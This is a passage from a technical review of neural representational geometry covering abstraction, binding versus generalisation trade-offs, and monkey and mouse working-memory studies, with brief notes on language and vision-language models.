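The generalisation error comes from a test that Bernardi, Benna and colleagues used to define abstraction in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020). They train a linear decoder to read a variable in some conditions of an experiment, then measure its accuracy in other conditions, which they call *cross-condition generalisation performance*. They call a variable abstract if this accuracy is significantly higher than it would be if the conditions had random patterns. An ordinary decoding test holds back some trials from every condition, so a decoder can pass it even if the conditions have nothing in common.

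In one experiment, two monkeys saw one of four images on each trial and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. Every 50–70 trials, the correct responses to all four images reversed without warning, so the monkeys had to keep track of which set of rules, or *context*, applied. Just after an image appeared, an ordinary decoder could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but a decoder tested on conditions it had not been trained on performed at chance. At that point, the area had information about the context, but not in an abstract form.

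Bernardi and colleagues also use a *parallelism score*, which is the average cosine between the directions that encode a variable in different conditions. With only four conditions there are two such directions, and the score is the subspace correlation. (Strictly, they pair the conditions in every possible way and report the highest score.)

Decoders generalise better when they train on more conditions. The theory of Johnston and colleagues suggests that this happens because the conjunctive parts of the training conditions point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged, while the linear part stays the same. With d_L² = d_N² = 9 and σ = 1, training on three positions instead of one would reduce the error at a new position from 14% to about 10%.

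A second measure from Bernardi and colleagues is closely related to binding. Their task had eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. *Shattering dimensionality* is the average accuracy of a linear decoder over all 35 splits, and a high value means that the code can support many different responses. If the four juice offers lie at the corners of a rectangle, no linear decoder can separate the pair high-left and low-right from the pair low-left and high-right. A conjunctive term makes the pairs separable by moving the corners out of the plane. These pairs are also the true scene and the swapped scene, so the same displacement prevents misbinding.

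In simulations, Bernardi and colleagues found many distorted squares that combined good generalisation with a high shattering dimensionality. The monkeys' neurons had this combination too. Before an image appeared, the hippocampus and both prefrontal areas represented context and reward abstractly. Average accuracy over all 35 splits was 70–75%, significantly higher than an undistorted code with the same generalisation would achieve. A compromise between generalisation and dimensionality is therefore realistic for a brain. But each trial showed only one image, so the experiment did not test whether the neurons could keep two items apart.

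It is less clear whether the monkeys' choices depended on this geometry. When they made mistakes, cross-condition performance for context was 7–11 percentage points lower, and ordinary decoding accuracy was 5–7 points lower. Only the first drop was significant, but the uncertainty was about three times as large for ordinary accuracy as for cross-condition performance, so the data do not establish that the two measures behaved differently.

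Researchers can manipulate the geometry directly in artificial networks. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave Llama and Qwen models a text version of the task with four made-up words. In some sessions, a model inferred from a single error that the rules had reversed. The parallelism score for context was 0.50 in those sessions and 0.41 in the others, and cross-condition performance was 85% compared with 75%. Zeng and Wang then trained models to make the directions for context, response and outcome more parallel, without training them to predict the task's text. The share of sessions with successful inference rose from 16% to 43%. This supports a causal role for parallel directions, but the training compared trials by context, so the models may also have learned something about the contexts themselves.

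The link also appears outside tasks with hidden contexts. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.7 between how parallel a network's directions were and how accurately it recognised shapes in combinations absent from its training data.

### When parallel directions fail

A high parallelism score does not guarantee generalisation. Suppose a decoder places a low left offer at 0 on its scale and a high one at 4, with the boundary at 2. If moving an offer from left to right adds 3, a low right offer is at 3 and a high one at 7. The value directions are perfectly parallel, but the decoder classifies both right offers as high because the four offers form a slanted parallelogram instead of a rectangle.

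The theory of Johnston and colleagues excludes this case by making the position side of the rectangle perpendicular to the value side. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue that networks need this kind of orthogonality to generalise to unseen combinations under standard training. This orthogonality is between the directions for different features, such as value and position, whereas the orthogonality that helps binding is between the directions for the same feature in different positions. A code can have either kind without the other, so a report of "orthogonal representations" could imply good generalisation or good binding, depending on which directions the researchers compared.

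Generalisation can also fail if the test conditions are much closer together than the training conditions, or if the noise is stronger in some directions and tilts the decoder's boundary, so researchers need to test a decoder across conditions as well as measure angles. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) did both for the positions of a player and its prey.

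### More features and more values

Both kinds of error become more common when objects can differ in more ways. Johnston and colleagues compare codes with the same *power*, which is the average squared distance of the patterns from their mean. For K features with n values each, a linear part with power P_L gives neighbouring values a distance of

> d_L = √(12·P_L / (K(n² − 1)))

More features divide the power among more axes, and more values divide each axis into smaller steps. The conjunctive distance, √(2·P_N), does not shrink, because every combination has its own direction. However, the number of possible swaps increases, since two objects that differ in j features have 2^(j−1) − 1 wrong pairings (one for two features, three for three and seven for four).

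The total of 18 in the earlier table corresponds to a power of 9. If the linear and conjunctive parts each get half of this and σ is still 1, the error rates are:

| Objects | Misbinding rate | Generalisation error for neighbouring values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 features, 2 values each | 0.4% | 14% |
| 2 features, 4 values each | 1% | 39% |
| 4 features, 2 values each | 3% | 27% |

Dividing the power differently does not solve the problem for larger sets. With two features and four values, giving the linear part 8.5 of the 9 units of power reduces the generalisation error to 21% but raises misbinding to 13%. With two values, the same division gave 2% and 6% respectively. Johnston and colleagues find that codes with low rates of both errors still exist for larger sets, but over a narrower range. They also find that putting all the power into the conjunctive part is the most efficient way to reduce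 errors overall for these sets, so the only reason to include a linear part is the need to generalise.

### What the formulas assume

The theory describes an idealised population in which all conjunctive shifts have the same length and are perpendicular to each other. Johnston and colleagues consider exactly equal lengths unlikely. If some shifts are smaller than others, the population will confuse some scenes more often than the formula predicts. The perpendicularity assumption is less demanding because random directions in a large population are nearly perpendicular. The formula for ρ also cannot produce a negative correlation, so it does not cover populations in which a higher value has opposite effects on the two sides.

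The theory assumes that the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction. Real noise may be stronger along the line between the true and the swapped scene, which would make misbinding more common. The theory also assumes that two offers bring no more noise than one, whereas in the palimpsest model of working memory each item adds its own noise. Under that model, two offers would double the noise variance and raise the misbinding rate for d_N² = 9 from 0.4% to 1.7%.

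The misbinding formula also assumes an optimal decoder, which knows the average pattern for every scene and picks the most likely scene. The formula therefore gives roughly the lowest misbinding rate any brain could achieve with this activity. A brain that looks up one item at a time may do worse. The generalisation formula describes a simpler decoder, and in real data it also needs a correction for estimation error. When the decoder learns the average patterns from few trials, random errors turn its direction away from the shared one, much as a larger d_N would. But these errors don't help separate swapped scenes.

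Other theories derive similar trade-offs from different starting points. *Bound by semanticity* (2025) starts from limits on how finely a system can resolve differences in meaning, and derives a trade-off between generalising and telling items apart. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, derives another for networks such as CLIP, which convert an image and a caption into two vectors of length 1 and score the match by their inner product. Such a network should give similar vectors to different wordings of the same caption. But if "a red car and a blue dog" and the caption with the colours swapped both have an inner product of at least 1 − δ with the vector for a plain list of the same words, each is within √(2δ) of the list. The two captions are then at most 2√(2δ) apart, so the correct caption's score for any image can exceed the swapped caption's by no more than this. If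 δ is 0.02, the limit is 0.4.

This argument needs no assumptions about noise or perpendicular shifts. But when Lo measured 18 trained models, the swapped captions were only about 25–35% as far apart as the limit allowed. Those models could have placed the captions much further apart without moving either one away from the list, so the trade-off does not explain why the models confuse them.

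## Monkeys choosing between two offers

Johnston and colleagues developed their theory to explain recordings from six rhesus macaques that chose between two gambles for juice. The first gamble appeared for 0.4 seconds on a randomly chosen side of a screen. After a 0.6-second blank, the second appeared on the other side. After another blank, both gambles returned, and the monkey chose one by looking at it for 0.2 seconds.

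Each gamble appeared as a bar. Its colour indicated the prize, either 0.165 or 0.24 millilitres of juice, and the size of the coloured part indicated the chance of winning. For example, a 60% chance of the large prize is worth 0.144 millilitres on average, and an 80% chance of the small one is worth 0.132. The monkeys liked risk, so Johnston and colleagues used each session's choices to estimate how much the monkey valued each gamble. The monkeys picked the better gamble about 82% of the time, and about 80% of the time in a version where the gambles did not reappear, so they could compare the two from memory.

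### Estimating the value directions

The researchers recorded 929 neurons in five brain regions that respond to reward, using two monkeys for each region. In its simplest form, their model of each neuron was

> firing rate = b₀ + b₁ · value + b₂ · side + b₃ · value · side

Value runs from 0 to 1, and side is 1 for left and −1 for right. Raising an offer's value from 0 to 1 therefore changes a neuron's firing rate by b₁ + b₃ if the offer is on the left and by b₁ − b₃ if it is on the right. The sums b₁ + b₃ for all the neurons give the direction v_L, and the differences b₁ − b₃ give v_R.

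Suppose there are only two neurons. The first has b₁ = 1 and b₃ = 0, so it responds to value equally on both sides. The second has b₁ = 0 and b₃ = 0.5, so it fires more as the value of a left offer increases and less as the value of a right offer increases. Then v_L is (1, 0.5), v_R is (1, −0.5), and the subspace correlation is (1 − 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.6. In an additive code, b₃ would be zero for every neuron.

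Johnston and colleagues compared this model with one that left out b₃ and one that treated all changes in firing as noise. The model with the interaction fitted best for 10–19% of neurons, depending on the region:

| Region | Neurons | Interaction fits best | Left–right correlation above zero | Predicted misbinding below chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 242 | 12% | yes | yes |
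| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 156 | 12% | yes | yes |
| Pregenual cingulate cortex | 255 | 10% | yes | yes |
| Posterior cingulate cortex | 152 | 19% | no | yes |
| Ventral striatum | 124 | 13% | yes | no |

In the 2022 version of the study, Johnston and colleagues looked for one cluster of neurons for left offers and another for right offers, as there would be if the brain used slots made of separate neurons. They found no sign of these clusters in any region.

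### The noise ceiling

Noise alone lowers the correlation between two estimated directions, so a correlation below 1 does not show that the true directions differ. Suppose the true value directions for left and right are the same unit vector, and each estimate contains an independent error of length 1. In a large population, the errors will be nearly perpendicular to the true direction and to each other. Each estimate then has a length of about √2 and their inner product is about 1, so their correlation is about 1/2. The value directions of a purely additive code would therefore appear to be about 60° apart.

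Researchers therefore compare the correlation with a *noise ceiling*, the correlation they would expect from parallel directions with the same amount of noise. Johnston and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples from their trials, with repeats allowed, and estimated the left and right directions in each. To calculate the ceiling, they correlated left directions from different samples, and did the same for right directions. The correlations between left and right were significantly below this ceiling in all five regions, both while an offer was on the screen and during the blank that followed. They were also significantly above zero in every region except the posterior cingulate.

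This ceiling may be too high, because all the samples come from the same trials and share their errors. In the example above, resampling adds another error of about length 1 to each estimate. Two resampled left directions share the true arrow and the original error, so their correlation is about 2/3. A resampled left direction and a resampled right direction share only the true arrow, so their correlation is about 1/3. The correlation between parallel directions would therefore fall well below the ceiling. The gap shrinks as the estimates get more precise, but it always biases the comparison towards concluding that the directions differ.

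Splitting the trials into two halves avoids the problem, because the halves have independent errors. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, which shares some authors with the monkey study, used half-splits to compare how neurons mapped a player's position in a video game with how they mapped that of the prey the player was chasing. The average similarity of the two maps was 0.13 on a scale where 1 means identical, but the ceiling was only 0.22, so the low value is weak evidence that the maps were close to orthogonal.

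### Predicting the two kinds of error

Other evidence for a conjunctive term in the monkey study does not depend on the ceiling. Johnston and colleagues sorted offers into high and low, leaving out the middle 30%, and measured the distances between the average patterns for high and low offers on each side. Noise normally inflates these distances, so they used a measure that compares differences across separate sets of trials, where the noise averages out. From the six distances between the four patterns, they estimated the linear distance d_L and the conjunctive distance d_N.

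The linear distance was significant in every region, and the conjunctive distance in every region except the ventral striatum. The ventral striatum is therefore the only region where noise and a ceiling that is too high might fully explain a low correlation between left and right. But it also had the fewest neurons, which makes a conjunctive distance harder to detect.

Johnston and colleagues then put these distances into their error formulas and predicted misbinding below chance in the four regions with a significant conjunctive distance. However, any d_N above zero gives a predicted rate below chance. The predicted rates also depend on how many neurons the researchers recorded. For the earlier code that mixed up the offers 24% of the time, recording twice as many neurons of the same kind, with independent noise, would double d_N² and lower the rate to 16%. The brain has far more neurons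 than any of these samples, so the predictions do not estimate how often a monkey misbinds.

The researchers pooled neurons recorded in different sessions and monkeys and analyzed them as if they had been recorded together. This preserves each neuron's average response but loses any noise that neurons share, and shared noise could make misbinding either more or less common.

The predictions for generalisation are easier to check. Johnston and colleagues trained decoders on one side and tested them on the other. They did better than chance in every region, including the posterior cingulate, where the subspace correlation was not significantly above zero. The decoders' error rates were nearly identical to the predicted ones.

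Johnston and colleagues take this agreement as indirect support for their predictions about misbinding. It does suggest that they estimated the distances and the noise well. But the misbinding formula also assumes that two offers produce the sum of their separate patterns, and the decoding test cannot check this because the decoders only had to classify one offer at a time.

### When the first offer becomes a memory

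Johnston and colleagues also compared first offers with second offers. No region had a significant conjunctive distance between the two, so the code for an offer's value was similar whether the offer came first or second.

When the second offer appears, however, the monkey also has to remember the first. To separate the two offers, the researchers fitted a model with one set of terms for the remembered offer and another for the current one. In all five regions, the correlation between the two value directions was below the noise ceiling and not significantly different from zero. The code for the first offer's value must therefore rotate between perception and memory.

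The researchers had expected partly aligned directions and describe full orthogonality here as surprising. They suggest orthogonality might help the brain calculate the difference between the two values. This fits the earlier calculation for arrows of fixed length, in which widening the angle from 60° to 90° halved the error variance of the difference. Their suggestion does not explain why the brain would give up generalisation in one case and keep it in the other.

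The result is least convincing for the ventral striatum, the only region where a decoder could not recover the remembered value. If the neurons there carry no information about the first offer, the direction estimated for that offer is pure noise and will be nearly perpendicular to any other direction. Estimates of it from resamples of the same trials would still correlate with each other at about 0.5, so noise alone could pass the test for orthogonality.

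Because the remembered and current offers have separate directions, this task does not require the semi-orthogonal code for side, although that code may make the choice easier. Suppose a population simply adds together patterns for the remembered value, the current value and the side of the current offer. The remembered offer must be on the opposite side, so the activity determines which value belongs to which side. For example, if the remembered offer is better and the current one is on the right, the monkey should look left. A decoder that only takes a weighted sum could not apply this rule, because the same comparison of values calls for opposite movements depending on the side. A decoder with one more step could, even if the value directions for left and right were parallel.

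### Do poor choices come from misbinding?

If monkeys sometimes choose the worse gamble because they have swapped the values, their neural activity should look different on those trials. Testing this requires simultaneously recorded neurons, so Johnston and colleagues used only the 12 sessions with at least ten neurons: six from the orbitofrontal cortex, four from the pregenual cingulate and two from the posterior cingulate. They trained a decoder only on trials where the monkey chose well, to tell from activity after the second offer which side had the better gamble. They then used the decoder to measure how far activity on other trials lay towards the correct answer.

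On poor choices, activity lay less far towards the correct side in the orbitofrontal cortex (p = 0.04) and the posterior cingulate (p < 0.001), but the difference was not significant in the pregenual cingulate (p = 0.36). A decoder for whether the first or second offer was better showed no significant drop in any of the three areas. Johnston and colleagues conclude that activity on poor choices shifts towards a spatial swap rather than a temporal one. With six tests, the orbitofrontal result would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons, and the posterior cingulate result is based on two sessions.

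A simpler explanation for the shift is that the decoder may have learned to read the planned eye movement, because on every trial used to train it, the monkey was about to look at the better side. On a poor choice, the monkey looks at the worse side, so a movement signal would shift towards the wrong side even if the neurons had paired both values with the right places.

Another analysis compared whole trials. Suppose a high offer appears on the left and then a low one on the right. A spatial swap would make this look like a high offer on the right followed by a low one on the left. A temporal swap would make it look like a low offer on the right followed by a high one on the left. In the posterior cingulate, activity differed significantly between trials that a spatial swap would confuse, but not between those that a temporal swap would confuse. The orbitofrontal, ventromedial and pregenual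 regions had the opposite pattern, and in the ventral striatum, activity differed significantly in both comparisons.

The whole-trial results fit poorly with the predicted misbinding rates. Three of the four regions that should bind value to side did not significantly separate the trials that a spatial swap would confuse, while the ventral striatum, which should not bind value to side, did. The whole-trial analysis divides the data into eight conditions instead of four, so it may have missed real differences. Still, only the posterior cingulate shows significant evidence of spatial binding in both analyses.

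The whole-trial activity patterns did not distinguish a pair of high offers shown left then right from a pair shown right then left, and the same was true of low offers. Since two offers in the same category can still differ in value, Johnston and colleagues expected more poor choices when both offers were high or both were low than when one was high and the other low. They found this even when the difference in expected value was the same. But expected value is the average amount of juice, not how much the monkey wanted the gamble. If monkeys are less sensitive to differences among very good or very bad gambles, they would make more mistakes with such pairs even without swapping the two offers' values.

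Monkeys also choose badly for reasons other than misbinding. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* found that they were substantially less accurate when offers came one after another than when they came together, and that they favoured the second offer. Swaps would not produce this bias. Johnston and colleagues only recorded neural activity. To establish that misbinding causes some of the mistakes, researchers would have to change activity along the relevant directions and see whether choices change as predicted.

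### Side, movement and gaze

The planned eye movement could also affect the angle between the value directions. Choosing the left offer always meant looking left, so a good left offer makes that movement more likely and a good right offer makes it less likely. A neuron that prepares leftward movements would therefore behave like the second neuron in the two-neuron example, which lowered the correlation from 1 to 0.6. Such a neuron would help the monkey look at the better offer, but it would represent a tentative decision instead of storing the two values separately.

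Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that their task confounds the side of an offer with the action that selects it. They argue that leaving choice out of their model would bias the measured correlation and the noise ceiling equally. That is doubtful for a movement signal, which has the same sign in both estimates when the ceiling compares left with left or right with right, but opposite signs when the measured correlation compares left with right. A task could separate the two explanations if monkeys learned which movement selected each offer only after seeing both offers.

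Gaze raises a similar problem. If the monkeys looked at each offer as it appeared, the different directions for left and right could partly reflect where they were looking. *Gaze-centered gating, reactivation, and reevaluation of economic value in orbitofrontal cortex* (2024) recorded 248 orbitofrontal neurons and reported that their coding of value depended on gaze. The paper also describes animals looking at empty parts of the screen after an offer has gone, when they may be evaluating it again.

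*Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values* (2025) questions whether this region represents a single overall value. When offers differed in sweetness and probability, many neurons responded to only one attribute, or to both in ways that did not match how much each mattered to the animals' choices. If the same holds for gambles, a "value direction" is a mixture of directions for prize and probability, and the brain would also have to keep track of which prize goes with which probability.

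### Two versions and other experiments

Johnston and colleagues changed several of their conclusions between the 2022 version of the study, revised in February 2023, and the version of September 2023. *Nature Neuroscience* published the study a year later. Both preprints analyse the same 929 neurons, and both report that the left and right directions are below the noise ceiling everywhere and above zero except in the posterior cingulate. The estimated distances differ:

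| | Earlier version | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No significant conjunctive distance between sides | pregenual cingulate | ventral striatum |
| No significant linear distance between high and low offers across sides | both cingulate regions | none |
| Significant conjunctive distance between first and second offers | all five regions | none |

The researchers had changed how they fitted the distances, among other things. Claims about what a region specialises in, such as binding in the posterior cingulate, are therefore less secure than the general finding that value and side interact.

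The September 2023 version also uses a different test against behaviour, the decoder test. In the earlier version, Johnston and colleagues reported that closer alignment between value directions in the orbitofrontal cortex and both cingulate regions correlated with more poor choices. The correlations were weak, between 0.15 and 0.21, and appeared only during the blank after an offer. According to the methods, the correlations use 500 random resamples of each session's trials. Resamples are not independent observations, so this is much weaker evidence than a correlation across 500 sessions would be.

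Huidi Li, Earl Miller and colleagues, working in a different laboratory, found a similar separation by order. They recorded hundreds of neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex while two animals saw two targets and their values in sequence. The Picower Institute at MIT reported in 2026 that the neurons represented the first and second targets in more nearly orthogonal subspaces before the decision. This supports the idea that the brain separates a remembered option from a new one, but the study did not test whether value directions differ between left and right.

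Neurons do not always represent competing items in separate subspaces. *Diverse neuronal activity patterns contribute to the control of distraction* (2025) found that neurons in the prefrontal and parietal cortex did not represent the locations of a target and a conspicuous distractor in orthogonal subspaces. That analysis covered only 150–200 milliseconds after the items appeared, so the representations could still separate later.

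## Moving items into and out of their subspaces

Separate subspaces help only if the brain can put each item into the right one and read it out when needed. In a tensor product, multiplying an item's pattern by a role vector puts the item into that role's subspace, and unbinding retrieves it. Neurons would need connections that do something equivalent. A failure at either step could cause a swap even if the subspaces were perfectly orthogonal.

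Several laboratories have recorded neurons while animals stored items, reordered them or selected one. Not all of these experiments test binding. A test of binding needs items that could swap places or features, so that each scene has a counterpart with the same contents paired differently.

### A subspace for each position in a sequence

Memory for order meets this condition, because 5-2-4 and 4-2-5 contain the same items. In *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex*, Xie, Hu and colleagues trained two monkeys to watch two or three targets appear one after another, each at a different one of six places on a ring. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, the monkeys had to look at those places in the same order.

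The researchers imaged 3,609 neurons in one monkey's lateral prefrontal cortex and 1,716 in the other's, and analysed the last second of the delay. They estimated how each neuron responded to every combination of place and rank (first, second or third). This gave 18 population patterns, six for each rank. For each rank, they found the plane that captured most of the differences among its six patterns.

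The three planes were nearly orthogonal. To measure their overlap, Xie and colleagues projected the patterns from one plane onto another and calculated how much of the patterns' variance remained. If two planes are 60° apart in every direction, a quarter of the variance remains, and at 80° only 3% does. Little remained for any pair of ranks. The researchers also estimated each plane twice, from separate halves of the trials. The two estimates overlapped strongly, so noise cannot explain the small overlap between planes for different ranks. The noise ceiling in the study of juice offers did not have this safeguard.

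Within each plane, the six places formed a ring, as they did on the screen. A short formula approximates all 18 patterns:

> pattern for place s at rank k = λ_k · (x_s · u_k + y_s · v_k)

The coordinates x_s and y_s give the position of place s on a ring that all ranks share. The directions u_k and v_k are the axes of the plane for rank k, and λ_k sets the size of the ring in that plane. The pattern for a whole sequence is the sum of the patterns for its items. In one monkey, the formula matched the estimated patterns with similarity scores of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.98 for the three ranks. These scores support the shared ring but do not test whether the item patterns sum, because the estimates already assumed that they do. In the second monkey, the geometry was similar for sequences of two items but less clear for sequences of three.

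The ring shrank with each rank, so later items had a weaker signal. The monkeys also recalled later items less accurately.

Xie and colleagues interpret the formula as a tensor product, with places as fillers and ranks as roles. Smolensky's binding units would each prefer the same place at every rank, but many of the recorded neurons changed their preference from rank to rank. One responded most to place 6 when it came first, to places 4 and 5 when they came second, and to places 3 and 4 when they came third. A neuron that adds up the activity of several binding units could respond this way, so the tensor product may still describe the population as a whole. Roughly a third of the neurons contributed to each rank, and these groups overlapped, so the ranks were not slots made of separate neurons.

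Decoders for the first and second ranks also worked on sequences left out of the training data, and they transferred between sequences of two and three items, although not in every patch of cortex. But a decoder trained on one rank hardly worked on another. Johnston and colleagues' theory predicts this generalisation error for nearly orthogonal subspaces, and the shared ring does not prevent it.

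The small remaining overlap between subspaces resembled the pattern of the monkeys' mistakes. The subspaces for neighbouring ranks overlapped more than those for the first and third, and the second and third overlapped more than the first and second. When the monkeys recalled a place at the wrong rank, they usually moved it to a neighbouring one, and they did so more often for later items. Xie and colleagues suggest that the overlap causes these errors. However, three ranks allow only a few comparisons, and the weaker signal for later items could also explain why errors were more common for them. On error trials the rings almost disappeared, which could mean that the monkeys had lost the item or had stored another one instead, because either would blur the average pattern for the correct place.

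### How items enter and change places

Calcium imaging is too slow to follow an item into its subspace, as Chen (2024) notes in *Flexible control of sequence working memory in the macaque frontal cortex*. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Oscillatory control over representational geometry of sequence working memory*, therefore recorded both spikes and local field potentials, the slower voltage changes that many nearby cells produce together. After each item appeared, the strength of the theta rhythm (about 3–8 cycles per second) briefly carried information about the item's location, whatever its rank. The timing of spikes within the theta cycle was instead related to the memory subspace of a particular rank.

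This relationship was disrupted when the monkeys made errors, so theta may help direct each item to its subspace. If so, timing would play a different role than it does in binding by synchrony. It would matter while an item enters memory, and afterwards the direction of the activity would encode the item's rank. The evidence is correlational, since the experimenters didn't alter the rhythm to test whether items would then enter the wrong subspace.

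Items can also move between subspaces after entering them. In *Mental programming of spatial sequences in working memory*, Tian, Chen and colleagues had monkeys memorise a sequence and then gave them a cue to sort it forwards or backwards. Depending on the cue, the items stayed in their rank subspaces or swapped, and the reordering involved two additional, temporary subspaces. These serve the same purpose as the temporary variable a programmer uses to swap two values. If the first item moved into the second item's subspace before that subspace was empty, the two patterns would add together and a decoder could no longer separate them.

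The subspaces for successive steps may not always be independent. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* describes evidence that prefrontal subspaces for different steps of a future sequence are correlated in ways that reflect the structure of the task, even when the animal rests. Some overlap may therefore encode which steps can follow each other, but it would also increase crosstalk between them.

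### Rotating a sound into memory

The brain also has to protect stored information from new input. Libby and Buschman, in *Rotational Dynamics Reduce Interference Between Sensory and Memory Representations*, recorded 522 neurons in the auditory cortex of seven mice that heard sequences of four chords. Each sequence began with the chords A and B or with X and Y, then came C or C*, and finally D. C usually followed AB and C* usually followed XY, but on 20% of trials the mice heard the less likely chord.

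For each pair of alternatives, the researchers found the direction in which activity best distinguished the two chords while they were playing. On the first day, the A/X direction was 94° from the C/C* direction. By the fourth day, the angle had fallen to 77°, so hearing A moved activity partly towards the pattern for C, in effect a prediction of C. The same alignment meant that when C* unexpectedly followed A, it pushed activity along the A/X direction towards X, and the sensory code indicated the wrong first chord.

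The correct information was still present in another direction. While the third chord was playing, a new decoder could still distinguish sequences that had begun with A from those that had begun with X. On the fourth day, the direction it used was 94° from the C/C* direction, so the third chord hardly affected this information.

Two types of neuron produced this memory direction. *Stable* neurons kept their preference for A or X, while *switching* neurons reversed theirs. Suppose one neuron of each type fires more for A at first, so the difference between their responses to A and X is (1, 1). Later the stable neuron still fires more for A, but the switching neuron fires more for X. The difference is now (1, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 1). Quanta Magazine's *The Brain Rotates Memories to Save Them From New Sensations* (2021) reports that in Libby and Buschman's models, this mechanism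 needed fewer neurons and less energy than the alternatives.

The experiment demonstrates protection from interference but not binding. A and X appeared only in first position, and C and C* only in third. No sequence also appeared with its items swapped, so an additive code with one set of units for A and X and another for C and C* would have been unambiguous.

Rotation is also only one way to protect a memory. In *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in working memory circuits*, Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues built four artificial networks that could remember a direction while ignoring a later distractor. In the first, the memory blocks the units that pass on sensory input. In the second, the connections between memory units are so strong that new input has little effect. The third randomly changes each unit's preferred direction, and the fourth has stable and inverting units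 much like those in the mice. When a distractor arrives in the fourth network, its effects on the two groups nearly cancel. If 55% of the units are stable and 45% are inverting, only a tenth of the distractor's effect remains.

The researchers compared these networks with recordings from macaques' medial superior temporal area, which processes visual motion. A combination of blocking and inversion fitted the recordings best. A rotation between sensory and memory codes may therefore provide only part of the protection.

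### Selecting one item for output

An animal that has stored two items in separate subspaces often needs only one of the items. In *Shared mechanisms underlie the control of working memory and attention*, Panichello and Buschman showed two monkeys a coloured square in an upper position and another in a lower position. After a delay, a cue indicated which colour to report. The monkeys waited again and then looked at the matching colour on a colour wheel.

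The colours could swap positions, so the task required binding. It also avoided two problems with the study of juice offers. The wheel appeared at a random rotation, so the monkeys could not plan an eye movement in advance, and they had to look at the centre of the screen until they answered.

Before the cue, activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex represented the upper and lower colours in two nearly perpendicular planes. After the cue, the two planes were almost parallel, with each colour's plane measured on the trials when the monkey had to report that colour.

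| | Before the cue | After the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Median angle between the upper and lower planes, selected colours | 79° | 20° |
| Correlation between patterns for the same colour in the two positions | −0.07 | 0.14 |
| Angle between selected and unselected colours (middle half of estimates) | 80–86° | 76–82° |

Parallel planes alone would not let one decoder read both colours, because red in one plane could line up with green in the other. The correlation in the second row suggests that matching colours did become more similar. *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity* also describes corresponding colours as lining up in the monkeys' neurons after the cue.

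Noise could explain part of the fall in the angle, because it makes weak signals look more orthogonal than they are and the signal for the selected colour grew after the cue. But Panichello and Buschman also defined each plane with some trials and tested it on others. Before the cue, the colours covered more than twice as much area in their own plane as in the other one (p = 0.041). Noise in the estimates would not produce that difference if the two true planes were identical.

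The change resembles unbinding. Before the cue, the direction of the activity recorded both the colour and its position. Afterwards, the selected colour had largely the same format for both positions, so later neurons would need to learn only one way to read it. Semi-orthogonal subspaces are a fixed compromise between binding and generalisation, whereas these neurons kept the colours almost fully separate during storage and used a shared format at output. The unselected colour stayed nearly perpendicular to the selected one, which would limit crosstalk.

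The shared format appeared when the task required it. When the cue came before the squares, the planes were only about 35° apart soon after the squares disappeared. The planes were also less parallel on trials when the monkeys reported the colour inaccurately, so alignment may have affected accuracy.

Decisions have a similar effect. In the sequential choice task from Earl Miller's laboratory, Li, Chrysanthidis and Brincat (2026) found that the chosen and unchosen options rotated into orthogonal subspaces once the animals could decide. The chosen option's representation expanded and moved into a subspace that indicated the required action in the same way whether that option had come first or second. This subspace may well hold a movement plan, since the chosen option was also the target of the movement. The unchosen option remained in memory, and the Picower Institute suggests that keeping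 both could help an animal learn which choice led to a reward.

More separation between subspaces is not always better. In a task with pairs of high and low tones, *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* found that animals reused a subspace in the medial prefrontal cortex for memory at different stages of a trial. Greater neural overlap between the stages went with better performance. Reusing a subspace is harmless if it does not have to hold different items at the same time.

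### Where swaps happen

The monkeys in the colour task sometimes reported the other square's colour. Alleman, Panichello and colleagues (2024), in *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory*, used the task to ask when such errors arise. Fitting a mixture model to the monkeys' answers, they estimated that swaps made up 8–19% of one monkey's trials and 4–8% of the other's when the cue came after the colours. (These and the following ranges are 95% intervals.)

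Suppose green is above, blue is below, and the cue points to the upper square. A monkey that answers "blue" could have made the mistake in several ways:

| Possible mistake | What the activity would represent |
|---|---|
| Misbinding | blue above and green below, before the cue arrives |
| Misreading the cue | a cue to the lower square, with blue as the target |
| Misselection | the correct cue to the upper square, but with blue as the target |

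To tell these apart, Alleman and colleagues modelled activity before the cue as a sum of two colour patterns:

> activity = W_u · f(upper colour) + W_l · f(lower colour) + noise

Here f turns a colour into a list of numbers, and the matrices W_u and W_l turn that list into patterns for the two positions. Because the two matrices differ, the correct and misbound patterns also differ. The researchers could therefore predict both patterns for each trial and measure where the real activity lay between them, from 0 at the correct pattern to 1 at the misbound one.

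Just after the colours appeared, activity on swap trials was no closer to the misbound pattern than on correct trials in either monkey, so there is no evidence that the swaps began at encoding. In the last half second before the cue, there was a clear difference in the second monkey (0.01 to 0.17) but not in the first (−0.03 to 0.08). Storage errors may therefore explain some of the second monkey's swaps. The researchers found no evidence in either animal that swaps came from forgetting one of the colours.

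In the half second after the cue appeared, activity on swap trials shifted towards the misselected pattern in both monkeys, by 0.08 to 0.21 in the first and 0.05 to 0.22 in the second. The second monkey also showed signs of misreading the cue. Alleman and colleagues conclude that most swaps arise when the monkey selects the wrong item from a largely correct memory.

The evidence is stronger for the first monkey than for the second, whose shifts before and after the cue overlap considerably. Swaps were too rare for the researchers to analyse each brain area separately, so they pooled all the neurons from each session (80 to 181). Pooling could make a storage error in one area hard to detect.

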